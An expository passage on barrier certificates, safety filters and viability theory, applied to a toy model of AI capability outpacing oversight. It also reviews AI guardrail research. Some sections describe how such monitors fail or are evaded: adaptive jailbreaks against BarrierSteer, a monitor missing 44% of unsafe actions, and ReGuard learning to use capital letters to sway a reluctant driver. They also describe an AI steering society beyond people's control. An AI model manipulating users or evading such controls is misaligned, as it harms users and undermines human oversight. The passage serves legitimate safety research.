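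In many engineering models the control enters the equations linearly, so a computer can quickly find the allowed control closest to the one an operator wanted. Ames and colleagues describe uses of this method in cruise control, lane keeping and a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on an F-16 jet.

### Why the distance to the limit is not enough

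The obvious candidate for a barrier function in the gap model is the distance to the limit, 10 − g. Its rate of change is −r, which does not contain u because policy can change only how fast the gap will grow later.

Applying the same condition to 10 − g gives r ≤ 10 − g. Suppose r = 2. At g = 7 the condition holds under any policy, even full acceleration, although the society is already doomed. At g = 9 it fails under every policy. The test starts to fail only when the gap exceeds 8, but the last chance to stop in time was at 6. A regulator who watched only the size of the gap would also recognize the danger too late.

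One remedy is to differentiate again. The second derivative of 10 − g is −u, which does contain the control. Ames and colleagues describe *exponential* control barrier functions, which combine the distance to the limit with as many of its derivatives as necessary. Writing b for 10 − g, one such condition is

b″ ≥ −2b′ − b, or u ≤ 10 − g − 2r.

With unlimited brakes, this would keep any society that starts with g ≤ 10 and g + r ≤ 10 within the limit, but the gap model's brakes are limited. At g = 6 and r = 2, the condition allows u = 0 even though only full braking can still succeed. If growth then stays at 2, the condition requires full braking after three months and more than full braking immediately afterwards.

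h must therefore account for the strength of the brakes. Ames and colleagues show how to do this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, following it from each state, and setting h to the smallest margin along the way. In the gap model, using full braking as the manoeuvre gives h = 10 − g − r² for positive r, which matches the Hamilton-Jacobi value.

A weaker manoeuvre also gives a valid function, but with a smaller set. Braking at half strength gives 10 − g − 2r², which at r = 2 covers gaps only up to 2 instead of 6. The advantage of the smaller set is that it leaves half the braking strength for recovery. If an unexpected event pushes the gap from 2 to 3, h falls to −1, and full braking brings the society back into the smaller set in a little over six months. A society just outside the full survivable set has no spare braking strength and will overshoot the limit whatever it does.

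Ames and colleagues stress that if the inequality also has a solution in states outside the set, the allowed controls drive the system back after noise or modelling errors have pushed it out. For a society with poor measurements, a smaller set with this property is probably more useful than the largest set that theory allows.

### How to find a certificate

The gap model has two variables and its certificate fits on one line. For larger models, people need computers to search for B. The oldest general method is sum-of-squares programming, which relies on the fact that a sum of squared polynomials can never be negative. For example,

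g + r² − 10 = (g − 10) + r².

In an unsafe state, g − 10 is positive and r² is never negative, so B must be positive. Anyone can check the identity by hand without knowing how its author found it.

To find such identities automatically, the analyst writes B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and requires a similar identity for each inequality B must satisfy. Prajna and Jadbabaie show how to turn this into a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. For a polynomial of degree four in ten variables, the main unknown is a 66-by-66 table, compared with the 10²⁰ points of a ten-variable grid. If the degree stays fixed, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

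A sum-of-squares search can miss valid certificates because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. When the program has to find a control barrier function, the problem also stops being convex because some unknowns multiply each other. Ames and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to fix some of the unknowns, solve for the rest, and then swap. The method also requires polynomial dynamics, so the analyst has to rewrite or approximate any other dynamics in polynomial form.

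Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) developed a way to train them as Lyapunov functions, which prove stability. The method trains a network to satisfy the required inequalities at sample points. A separate program, called an SMT solver, then tries to prove that the inequalities hold everywhere. If the solver finds a state where they fail, the method adds that state to the samples and resumes training. The software tool FOSSIL uses the same loop to find barrier certificates.

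The checking step is necessary because a network can satisfy an inequality at a million sample points and violate it between them. This step used to be very slow. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, speed it up by computing simple upper and lower bounds for the inequality over small regions of states. If the bounds don't show whether the inequality holds in a region, they split that region, as Tabbara and colleagues do.

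On one problem this took 1.66 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635. A larger network took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The hardest problem took 36 minutes and required about three million regions. Most of the splitting happened where the network's value or the inequality was close to zero. A certificate with some slack is therefore easier to check than one for the exact survivable set, where full braking only just satisfies the inequality along the curved boundary. Networks built from linear pieces also allow an exact check of each piece, but in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) listing the pieces took most of the computing time.

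*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate checking step. During training, the method passes whole regions of states through the network and computes bounds that contain every possible output. The training error reaches zero only if these bounds satisfy all three certificate conditions, so an error of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

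The new method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems. Training and proof together took 1.1 seconds on average for a system with nine variables and non-polynomial dynamics. They took 1.0 seconds for a linear system with eight variables, compared with 47.7 seconds for FOSSIL and 67.8 seconds for a sum-of-squares tool.

The number of variables was a poor predictor of difficulty. The new method took 19 seconds on one system with only two variables, while FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that the size of network required depends more on the dynamics than on the dimension. The test systems also have exactly known equations and no controls left to choose, so these times give little idea of how hard a realistic social model would be.

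A certificate can be checked without trusting whoever proposed it. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and SMT solvers or the proof checker Lean verify them. Machine-written proofs are also becoming easier to produce in general. A regulator could accept a certificate from an AI company or an AI system if it trusted the checker and agreed with the mathematical model used in the proof.

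### When a certificate must exist

A failed search for a certificate leaves open whether one exists. Theorems that prove that a safe system has a certificate are called *converse* theorems.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, start with a system of four states. The system starts in state 1 and can move to state 2, then from there to state 3 or to state 4, which is unsafe. A barrier certificate assigns each state a number so that no permitted move increases the number and state 4 has a higher number than state 1. No certificate exists here, because the system can go from 1 through 2 to 4. If the system could move from 4 to 2 instead of from 2 to 4, assigning 1 to state 4 and 0 to the others would work. Any finite system has either a path from a starting state to an unsafe one or a certificate, but not both.

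Prajna and Rantzer prove a similar result for continuous systems, provided that the sets are closed and bounded and that some function strictly decreases along every path in the region under study. This condition excludes every path that stays in the region forever, including resting points. In a closed and bounded region, the function would decrease at no less than some fixed rate, so along such a path it would eventually drop below its own minimum. A society that survives forever within bounded limits follows such a path, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Prajna and Rantzer can sometimes avoid this problem by leaving out the area near a resting point.

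Later theorems rely on robustness instead. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves that every robustly safe system of ordinary differential equations has a barrier certificate. Roughly, a system is robustly safe if it stays safe under any sufficiently small change to its dynamics. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) derives a related result from stability theory.

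The gap model shows how demanding robustness is over unlimited time. Under the rule "brake fully, then hold", a society that starts at g = 5 and r = 2 comes to rest at a gap of 9. If something the model omits then made the gap drift upward by 0.01 a year, it would pass 10 after a century. The society has a certificate even though it is not robustly safe, so robustness is sufficient but not necessary for a certificate to exist. A rule that kept pushing the gap back down would resist the drift.

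For systems with controls, the strongest result applies to closed and bounded sets. Ames and colleagues explain that if some sufficiently regular rule keeps the system inside such a set, then any smooth function that describes the set is a control barrier function, as long as its gradient is not zero on the boundary. The gap model's survivable set is unbounded, because oversight can be ahead of AI by any amount. For unbounded sets, *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) gives an example in which one function describing a safe set satisfies the inequality and another does not. It also defines a weaker kind of control barrier function that every safe set has.

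Mestres and Cortés show that a control barrier function can exist even when no continuous rule satisfies its inequality. In their example, every state has an allowed control, but the allowed controls form two separate groups, so any rule has to jump between them. A policy with this structure would require sudden reversals, which might be harder for governments than for machines.

*On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that some safe systems have no barrier function with the properties that earlier work assumed. Barrier functions that also depend on time can prove such systems safe, at least when the systems have no controls.

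These theorems don't help much in finding a certificate. Ratschan's construction, for example, starts from the set of states the system can reach in finite time, and the main advantage of barrier methods is that they don't require computing that set.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that, in the model, no path from the certified starting states reaches an unsafe state. For a control barrier function, the proof also assumes that policy chooses an allowed control in every state along the path. The proof does not establish whether the equations describe the world, whether a gap of 10 is tolerable or whether a government will brake.

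The certificate worked out above covers societies that start with g up to 5 and r up to 2, and it may not hold beyond those limits. For a society that starts at g = 5 and r = 2.3, B is 0.29 and the gap would peak at 10.29.

Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem also covers only paths that stay within the region where someone has checked the inequalities. For example,

B = g + 4r − 10

is a valid certificate under full braking as long as r is between 0 and 2, because its rate of change is then r − 2. A society with oversight 20 units ahead but r = 6 has B = −6, which looks comfortably safe. Its gap would peak at 16. The formula still gives an answer outside the checked region, but the answer means nothing there.

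A system can be safe even if an analyst fails to find a certificate for it. Suppose an analyst tries to certify the society at g = 5 and r = 2 using only linear functions, B = g + cr − k. B must be positive in every unsafe state, so k can be at most 10. B must also be zero or less at the starting state, so c can be at most 2.5. But B must not rise at r = 2 under full braking, which requires c to be at least 4. No linear function meets all three conditions, but the society is safe, and adding a single squared term to B is enough to prove it.

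Similarly, a counterexample from a checking program shows only that a proposed function violates one of the inequalities in some state. The system may still be unable to reach disaster from that state.

Showing danger requires a separate proof. For the society at g = 7 and r = 2, the proof uses the quantity g + r², which starts at 11 and which no available control can reduce while the gap is growing. If growth ever falls below 1, r² is less than 1, so the gap must already be above 10. Otherwise, the gap rises by at least one unit a year and eventually passes 10.

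## Applying safety filters to AI systems

A control barrier function identifies the safe controls in each state, and engineers often use a *safety filter* to make the system use one of them. The filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It lets a proposed action through if the system can still stay safe afterwards, and replaces it if not. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the controller itself, which makes filters attractive for AI, because nobody can prove much about what a large language model will do next.

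### The parts of a filter

A filter needs a *fallback policy*, a control rule designed only for safety. The filter's *monitor* predicts whether the fallback would still succeed after the proposed action. If not, an *intervention rule* determines what to do instead. The simplest rule switches to the fallback, while a gentler one looks for the action closest to the proposed one that passes the check.

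In the gap model, the natural fallback is to brake fully until growth stops. Suppose a regulator reviews AI companies' plans every six months, and the gap is now 4 with growth at 2. If the companies propose to accelerate at the maximum rate, the gap would be about 5.06 and growth 2.25 after six months. Even full braking from there would let the gap peak at 10.1, so the regulator rejects the plan. If the companies instead propose to keep growth steady, the gap would be 5 after six months and peak at 9 under full braking, so the regulator approves the plan.

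The filter works indefinitely if the fallback would succeed from the starting state. The monitor passes a proposed action only if the fallback would also succeed from the next state. If the monitor rejects the action, the filter uses the fallback, which succeeds from the current state and therefore from the next one too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, whatever the controller proposes.

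### A game between an AI and a worst-case human

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends safety filters from cars and robots to AI systems that interact with people. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no harm at that moment, but the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A filter that looks ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

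Most AI alignment work concerns human *values*, which Bajcsy and Fisac treat as an objective to maximize. They distinguish these from *needs*, whose violation could cause unacceptable and often irreparable damage, such as injury or financial ruin. Needs are constraints, and safety means that the person's critical needs are always met. Some needs are universal, so designers can write them down in advance or a model can infer them from common sense. Others, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction, are specific to one person, and the AI has to learn them from what that person says or does.

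The full state has three parts: the condition of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal representation of the interaction, z. The AI has direct access only to z, so the filter works with z alone. For a chatbot, z might be a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. The controls are the AI's outputs, and the dynamics is a learned world model that updates z after each exchange. The person's actions are a disturbance, which the AI predicts will stay within a certain range. The acceptable set contains every z outside a failure set F, the set of states in which the AI judges that the person may have come to harm.

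The maximal safe set is then

The survivable set Ω* contains every initial state z₀ from which a single AI policy keeps the state z(t) outside the failure set F for all t ≥ 0, under every human policy within the predicted range.

This is a guaranteed survivable set with a person as the disturbance. To compute it, Bajcsy and Fisac propose a game in which the AI tries to maximize its smallest future safety margin, while a simulated opponent chooses the worst human behaviour within the range. The two sides could learn by playing against each other. An AI that always followed the resulting strategy would be safe but too cautious to be much use, so the strategy serves only as the fallback.

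The theorem holds for any AI inside the filter and any fallback. If the monitor judges the starting state safe under the fallback, and people's behavior stays within the predicted range, the state z never enters the failure set F. A poor fallback, such as half-strength braking in the gap model, confines the system to a smaller set of states and makes the filter intervene more often.

### What the theorem assumes

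The monitor has to predict correctly whether the fallback will work. Suppose the regulator in the gap model expects a braking strength of 0.5, but the real strength is only 0.25. At r = 2, the regulator will approve steady growth until the gap reaches 6, and the gap will then peak at 14.

For AI systems, both the monitor and the fallback would come from machine learning, so Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future. They warn that such assurances still allow very unlikely events with dramatic consequences. Their own equation for the safety value allows them too, because it averages over what the AI might observe next. If an action leads to a margin of 1 with 99% probability and −50 otherwise, the average is still positive, at 0.49, so a monitor based on this equation would approve the action despite a 1% chance of failure. Using the worst possible observation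 instead of the average would prevent this, but it would also shrink the safe set.

The guarantee also depends on people acting within the predicted range. If that range includes everything a person could physically do, there may be no safe states at all, since a child might microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot said. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore let designers exclude some behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action, but the guarantee fails if someone does so. They also suggest using language models to generate plausible human responses. This is practical, but a model that gives bad advice because it misunderstands people may also leave out their real reactions for the same reason.

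Even with a perfect monitor and predictable people, the theorem guarantees only that the AI's internal state z stays outside F. If the AI mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one, this can hold while the microwave catches fire. F includes any internal state that leaves harm possible, which helps when the AI is unsure but not when it is confidently wrong. In an informal test by Bajcsy and Fisac, GPT-4's response to a conversation about making popcorn included a warning that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. This is encouraging, but a guarantee would need a model that never overlooks such a hazard.

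### Guardrails that look ahead

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs and block the harmful ones. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) points out that blocking is not always safe. If an AI is driving a car toward an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer can cause a crash. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, therefore learns a monitor and a fallback together.

In Pandya and colleagues' main experiment, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles. The state is the car's position and heading, and the acceptable set contains the states in which the car is on the road and has not hit anything. A simulator supplies the dynamics, and the control is a choice between steering left, steering right and going straight. ReGuard is itself a small language model, with about a billion parameters, and receives the state only as a written description. The researchers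 trained it with reinforcement learning to estimate the smallest future distance to failure, much like the value V in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

They first let each guardrail steer the car by itself.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
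| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the version that knew the car's true state. The general-purpose models did much worse, though GPT-5 had almost no time to reason and newer models might do better.

ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the actions after which its fallback would have failed. The main condition of the filter theorem therefore did not hold, even in a simulated world with three state variables.

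Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around other language models, without retraining it for each one. It brought more cars safely to the goal than a classifier modelled on Llama Guard, an existing guardrail for language models. They trained the classifier to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped at every alarm, which is not an option on a real road. Pairing it with a good fallback hardly helped, because the alarm often came too late for any fallback to work.

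In a shopping task, the state was a web page with a full cart, and the agent had to bring the total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without the training and seven for GPT-4o. The test used too few carts to support strong conclusions.

In the experiment closest to the 2024 theory, ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre and had to persuade a simulated driver to make it. Its advice raised the share of safe trips from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who responded only to urgent-sounding advice. The driver was a fixed language model, not a worst-case human, and these results give no guarantee for any other driver.

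The method also requires a simulator that reliably shows when harm has occurred. This requirement is reasonable for a car or a shopping cart, but much harder to meet for advice about someone's health or career.

### Steering a model's internal states

A language model represents a conversation as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which changes with every token. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use this hidden state as the state of the system. They trained small neural networks to distinguish the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, and used these networks as barrier functions. The acceptable set contains the hidden states that every network classifies as safe. The control is a direct change to the hidden state. When a hidden state violates the barrier condition, their method, BarrierSteer, makes the smallest change needed to satisfy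 the condition.

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, using kinds of harmful requests that did not appear in training. The table shows how often attackers obtained a harmful response with nine standard methods and with an adaptive method that adjusts to the defended model.

| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | With BarrierSteer |
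|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

BarrierSteer did very well against standard attacks. SaP, the most similar earlier method, let through 23.9% of them on Ministral and took at least 58 times as long as BarrierSteer to correct each token. Against the adaptive attack, BarrierSteer worked very well on one model and poorly on another. An older steering method did better on Gemma, at 32%, but it also cut the model's score on a school mathematics test from 74% to 50%.

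BarrierSteer also has drawbacks. It barely changed general knowledge scores on most models, but Qwen's mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Steering Qwen a hundred times as strongly cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but it also made the model refuse 77% of harmless test requests instead of 29% and lowered its general knowledge score from 56% to 38%.

The underlying theorem assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the control directs. In the gap model, this would be like setting the gap directly instead of gradually changing its growth. Every acceptable state would then be survivable, and the only hard part would be defining the acceptable set correctly. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the trained networks capturing what makes text unsafe, and that it covers hidden states, not the text itself.

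At the standard steering strength, the guarantee also requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving the violation could take 69 tokens. This may partly explain why stronger steering helped against the adaptive attack.

Separately trained barriers can work together. In a test on Qwen with 14 categories of risk, a barrier for a single category cut the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and combining all 14 cut it to 0.9%. This matters because a realistic acceptable set will consist of many limits written by different people.

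### Governing an agent over many actions

Some harms build up so gradually that no single output looks wrong. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a filter for such cases. Its applications include conversation training at home for autistic adults. The state includes the conversation's history and an estimate of the user's mood, and the controls are the system's possible replies. A second program, the observer, checks each reply against a set of rules before the user sees it.

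A rule might require replies to a frustrated user to score at least 0.50 for empathy, with a tolerance of 0.05. A reply that scores 0.47 passes, but if a reply scores 0.21, the model has to try again or use a prepared response. When several rules apply at once, there may be no reply that satisfies them all. Ramnauth and colleagues claim only to approximate forward invariance, because nobody fully knows the dynamics of a conversation or its safe set.

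*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies Aubin's theory more directly, to AI agents that carry out long series of operations such as payments or loan decisions. An agent can have permission for each operation and still become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. In the paper's Agent Viability Framework, the state consists of statistics about the agent's recent behaviour and the thresholds that govern it. The acceptable set limits drift from the agent's usual behaviour, differences in how often the system blocks different groups of customers, and instability in the algorithm that sets the thresholds. The controls can tighten the thresholds or stop the agent, but relaxing the thresholds again normally requires a person. The framework has no explicit equation for the dynamics, so it extrapolates recent trends.

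Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel is not empty. But they count a stopped agent as viable, so the proof requires little more than a working off switch. They call the theorem "deliberately weak" and leave open whether the agent can keep running within its limits.

A more serious problem is that they forecast the time left before failure from a single index, a weighted average of the three safety margins. In their worked example, a loan agent gradually begins to block one group of applicants more often than others. After 300 applications the index is 0.760 and falling by 0.000624 per application, so it would reach zero after another 1,219. But the limit on unequal treatment would fail after about 181 more, because the other two margins are healthy and keep the average high. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but overstating the time left is the more dangerous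 error. In the example, a separate limit on unequal treatment triggers the intervention in time. They also suggest forecasting each margin separately, which would be clearly better.

The framework has software but no measured results yet, so nobody knows how often it would catch a failing agent or stop a healthy one. Marín and Chaudhary compared it on paper with eleven documented agent failures and rated its coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating was for a case where agents worked together, because the framework monitors each agent separately.

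### From one agent to a society

The designers of a filter for one agent can choose what counts as its state, because they can usually record everything it does. In a society, companies and government agencies each hold part of the relevant data, and they may not agree on what to measure. Small disagreements matter near the boundary of the survivable set. Suppose growth in the gap model is 2 and companies propose to hold it there for another six months. An agency that estimates the current gap at 5 calculates a peak of exactly 10 and approves, while an agency that estimates it at 5.5 calculates 10.5 and objects.

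A society also lacks a tested fallback. ReGuard could learn its fallback by crashing simulated cars, but a society cannot lose control of AI and start again. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that even existing AI systems typically lack a verified fallback. Stopping a single agent is usually safe if people can take over its work. But if hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI, a sudden halt could itself be a disaster.

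A society can at least test its brakes early. Suppose again that growth is 2 and the brakes have only half their expected strength. If the society first tries them at a gap of 2, it will see growth fall too slowly, but it can still keep the gap from exceeding 10 by continuing to brake. If it first tries them at a gap of 6, it will be too late. A society that tests early gives up some progress, but this is probably the only way to learn in time that the brakes are weak.

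A guardrail can protect people from a model because every output passes through it, but a society has no single point that everything passes through. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filter, and BarrierSteer protects people only if whoever runs the model leaves the filter on. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that unauthorized people must not be able to remove or alter a filter, and expect this to require standards and regulation. Some important changes also happen without any action that a filter could reject. For example, a ministry may come to rely on AI advice over several years without anyone proposing it.

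Giving every company its own filter does not solve this. Suppose the gap is steady at 8, and five companies each plan a release that would raise it by 1. Each company's monitor calculates a new gap of 9 and approves the release, but together the five releases raise the gap to 13.

Designers of a society-wide filter would also have to decide who is in control. In the gap model people hold the controls, but in Bajcsy and Fisac's game the AI holds them and people are the disturbance. That arrangement is reasonable for a chatbot that corrects its own advice, although Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could use the same methods to manipulate users. In the driving experiment, ReGuard learned to use capital letters to get a reluctant driver to listen. An AI system that steered a whole society away from predicted harm, whatever people chose, might meet their needs and still take away their control.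 To prevent this, the acceptable set would have to include only states in which people can overrule the filter. The safety guarantee would then have to hold even when they overrule it by mistake.

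## Allowing for model error and disagreement about the model

The regulator let the gap reach 14 because the filter relied on a single model, which predicted a braking strength of 0.5 when the actual strength was 0.25. A more cautious analyst specifies a range of possible model errors and looks for a policy that works across the whole range.

### One rule against every disturbance

Let w be the disturbance, D the range it must stay within, and x′ = f(x, u, w) the dynamics. The guaranteed survivable set is then

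Guar(K) = { x₀ in K : there is one rule for the controls such that, for every disturbance w(·) within D, x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0 }.

The rule can respond to the current state, and so to the effects of past disturbances, but it can't depend on future disturbances. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines the safe states of an epidemic in the same way, as those from which at least one strategy works for every scenario, and studies how the set of safe states changes with the range of scenarios.

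It matters whether a single rule must work for every disturbance or the rule can depend on the disturbance. Suppose a regulator has one inspection team and two labs, and each month one of the labs will try a dangerous experiment that only inspectors on site can stop. Sending the team to that lab prevents disaster, but no single posting covers both labs. A regulator who learns in time which lab it will be can prevent disaster indefinitely, while one who must post the team before knowing may fail in the first month.

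An analyst therefore has to specify what information the controller and the disturbance can each use. In discrete time, according to *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013), the input that comes first in the definition can depend only on the current state, while the second can also depend on the first. That paper gives any such advantage to the disturbance, which is the cautious choice. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) instead lets the controller use the disturbance's current action, and mentions a stricter version, the leadership kernel, in which it can't. Both papers call their set the discriminating kernel, even though they define it differently.

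Planning for the worst disturbance is useful even if it seems excessive for natural disturbances, which are not chosen to cause a disaster. As *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) points out, a rule that withstands the worst disturbance in the range also withstands all the others. This means nobody has to predict which one will occur.

### An adverse push in the gap model

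Suppose that something outside policy's control can speed up the growth of the gap:

r′ = u + w, with w between 0 and W.

The push w could come from better algorithms, weaker brakes or slower progress in oversight. Full braking is the best reply to any push, so the order of the quantifiers makes no difference here. It reduces growth by at least 0.5 − W a year, and the gap rises by at most r²/(1 − 2W) before growth stops. When r is positive and W is below 0.5, the guaranteed survivable set therefore contains the states where

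g + r²/(1 − 2W) ≤ 10.

| Largest push W | Highest gap that policy can save at r = 2 | Longest time until growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 years |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 years |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 years |
| 0.4 | −10 | 20 years |

Raising the push W from 0 to 0.1 lowers the highest safe gap by one unit, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by ten. At W = 0.4, a society with r = 2 is safe only if oversight is at least ten units ahead of AI. At W = 0.5, the push can cancel the brakes completely, so only societies whose gap is not growing are safe. Above 0.5, growth can speed up even under full braking. The set is then empty, because the gap eventually passes 10 however far ahead oversight starts.

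### Four views of Lake Bourget

People who have to manage something together often disagree about how it works. Alvarez and colleagues studied this problem using Lake Bourget in France. About 300 tonnes of phosphorus flowed into the lake in 1974, and in 1989 its water still held over 150 micrograms per litre (µg/l). The international norm for a clear, nutrient-poor lake is at most 10 µg/l. Treatment plants no longer discharge into the lake, so farming is now the main source of phosphorus.

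The study uses the lake model described earlier, in which people control how fast the phosphorus inflow changes. In the model, b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, a is the maximum rate of recycling from the sediment, m is the phosphorus concentration at which recycling reaches half its maximum, and q sets how steeply recycling rises with concentration. Earlier research had fitted the model to Lake Bourget, with b = 2.27, a = 102, m = 26.9 and q = 2.22.

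Alvarez and colleagues imagine a committee of four people who agree on what to measure, which states are acceptable and how fast the inflow can change, but disagree about the model.

| Member | Belief about the lake |
|---|---|
| 1 | The published values are right |
| 2 | q could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.3 |
| 3 | b could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.3 |
| 4 | A different formula applies, with more recycling at low concentrations |

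All four members want the inflow to be at least 25 tonnes a year, so that farming can continue, and the concentration to be at most 24.76 µg/l. Each can compute a survivable set from their own beliefs. The obvious compromise is the overlap of the four sets, since everyone agrees that the lake can be saved from any state in the overlap.

### Why the overlap can fail

The overlap of several survivable sets is not always survivable. The counterexample uses a simplified lake with two people, a mayor and a representative of the farmers' union, who believe in different parameter values. One state in the overlap lies on the edge of the mayor's set but inside the representative's. Under the mayor's model, only the fastest possible cut in inflow can save the lake from there, but that cut would move the lake along the edge of the mayor's set and out of the representative's, into a state the representative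 considers doomed.

The same thing can happen in the gap model without the push w. Suppose one adviser believes, as before, that full braking lowers growth by 0.5 a year. Another believes that it lowers growth at a rate of r/2, so braking works quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The gap rises by a total of r² according to the first adviser and 2r according to the second.

| Yearly growth r | Highest safe gap, first adviser | Second adviser | Overlap | Guaranteed set |
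|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Both advisers consider a society at g = 1 and r = 3 safe. The first expects four years of full braking to bring it to g = 9 and r = 1, where it can just manage to stop the gap at 10. The second thinks the gap would reach 11 from there.

The society is safe if either adviser is right and stays right, since full braking then leads to a peak of 10 or 7. Disaster is possible only if the brakes' behaviour changes over time. For example, the gap passes 10 if they behave as the first adviser expects for more than two but less than six years, and from then on as the second expects. The same is true of the simplified lake, where less inflow always means less phosphorus. Cutting inflow to the minimum as fast as possible is therefore the best policy under both models, and it saves the lake if either model stays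 correct. The overlap fails because the true dynamics might change along the way, or because a committee that has to keep agreeing might later split.

It seems quite possible that the effect of AI restrictions would change along the way. For instance, the first restrictions might slow development at a steady rate, and later ones might have less and less effect as companies learned to work around them.

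### The guaranteed set as a consensus

Alvarez and colleagues define a consensus as a set of lake states that meets two conditions. Every member of the group must believe that the lake can stay in the set, and in each state there must be at least one control that they all consider safe. They don't have to agree on where that control will lead, because they can apply it, measure the lake and choose again.

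To find such a set, the researchers treat the members' models as disturbances to a single model. They replace each disputed parameter with a range that covers everyone's beliefs. For the disagreement about the formula, they add a parameter between 0 and 1 that mixes the two versions. They prove that the guaranteed survivable set of this combined model is a consensus if it is not empty. This holds because the combined model allows whatever any member expects the lake to do.

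The parties don't have to agree on a model, or even reveal their beliefs to each other, because a trusted third party can do the calculation. That could suit AI companies, which may be willing to share internal forecasts with an auditor but not with their rivals. But they would still have to agree on the acceptable states and the available controls.

Combining ranges can make the problem harder than any member thinks. If one member thinks b = 2.1 and a = 80, and another thinks b = 2.2 and a = 100, the combined ranges also allow b = 2.1 with a = 100. A lake with those values loses phosphorus more slowly than the second member believes and recycles more than the first believes.

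The method also gives the most pessimistic member a veto. Suppose four experts on the gap model put the largest push at 0.1 and a fifth puts it at 0.4. The highest safe gap at r = 2 then falls from 5 to −10. Averaging the five estimates gives W = 0.16 and a limit of 4.1, but if the fifth expert is right, a society that starts at that limit could reach a gap of 24. An expert who wants stricter rules could also exaggerate their estimate to lower the limit.

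For Lake Bourget, the program found a consensus set for all four members in 939 seconds. When Alvarez and colleagues lowered the limit on phosphorus from 24.76 to 15 µg/l, the calculation took 1,244 seconds and the set was still not empty. They then let m range from 26 to 27 instead of fixing it at 26.9. The calculation took 7,123 seconds, and the set was empty.

The program takes longer to run because each uncertain parameter multiplies the combinations it has to check. The empty set is harder to explain, because holding the inflow at its minimum should keep the lake within the limit indefinitely. At the limit of 15 µg/l, the lake loses at least 2.2 × 15 = 33 µg/l of phosphorus a year. The minimum inflow adds 6.9, and recycling adds at most 24.9 under either formula, even with m = 26, so the concentration would fall by at least 1.1 µg/l a year. The empty result may come from how the program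 divided the problem into discrete steps. Before a committee gives up on its goals because of such a result, it should check whether some simple policy provably works.

### Choosing the range of disturbances

The guarantee may not hold in the real world if the assumed range of uncertainty is too narrow, but too wide a range leaves few or no safe states. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Viability Analysis of Constrained Waste-to-Energy Systems under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2025), ±10% uncertainty in the waste supply visibly shrank the safe set of a waste-to-energy system.

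The largest disturbance on record is a natural starting point, but for AI the record is short. An analyst can avoid choosing W by reporting the largest push that each state can withstand. For positive r in the gap model, this is

W = ½ × (1 − r²/(10 − g)).

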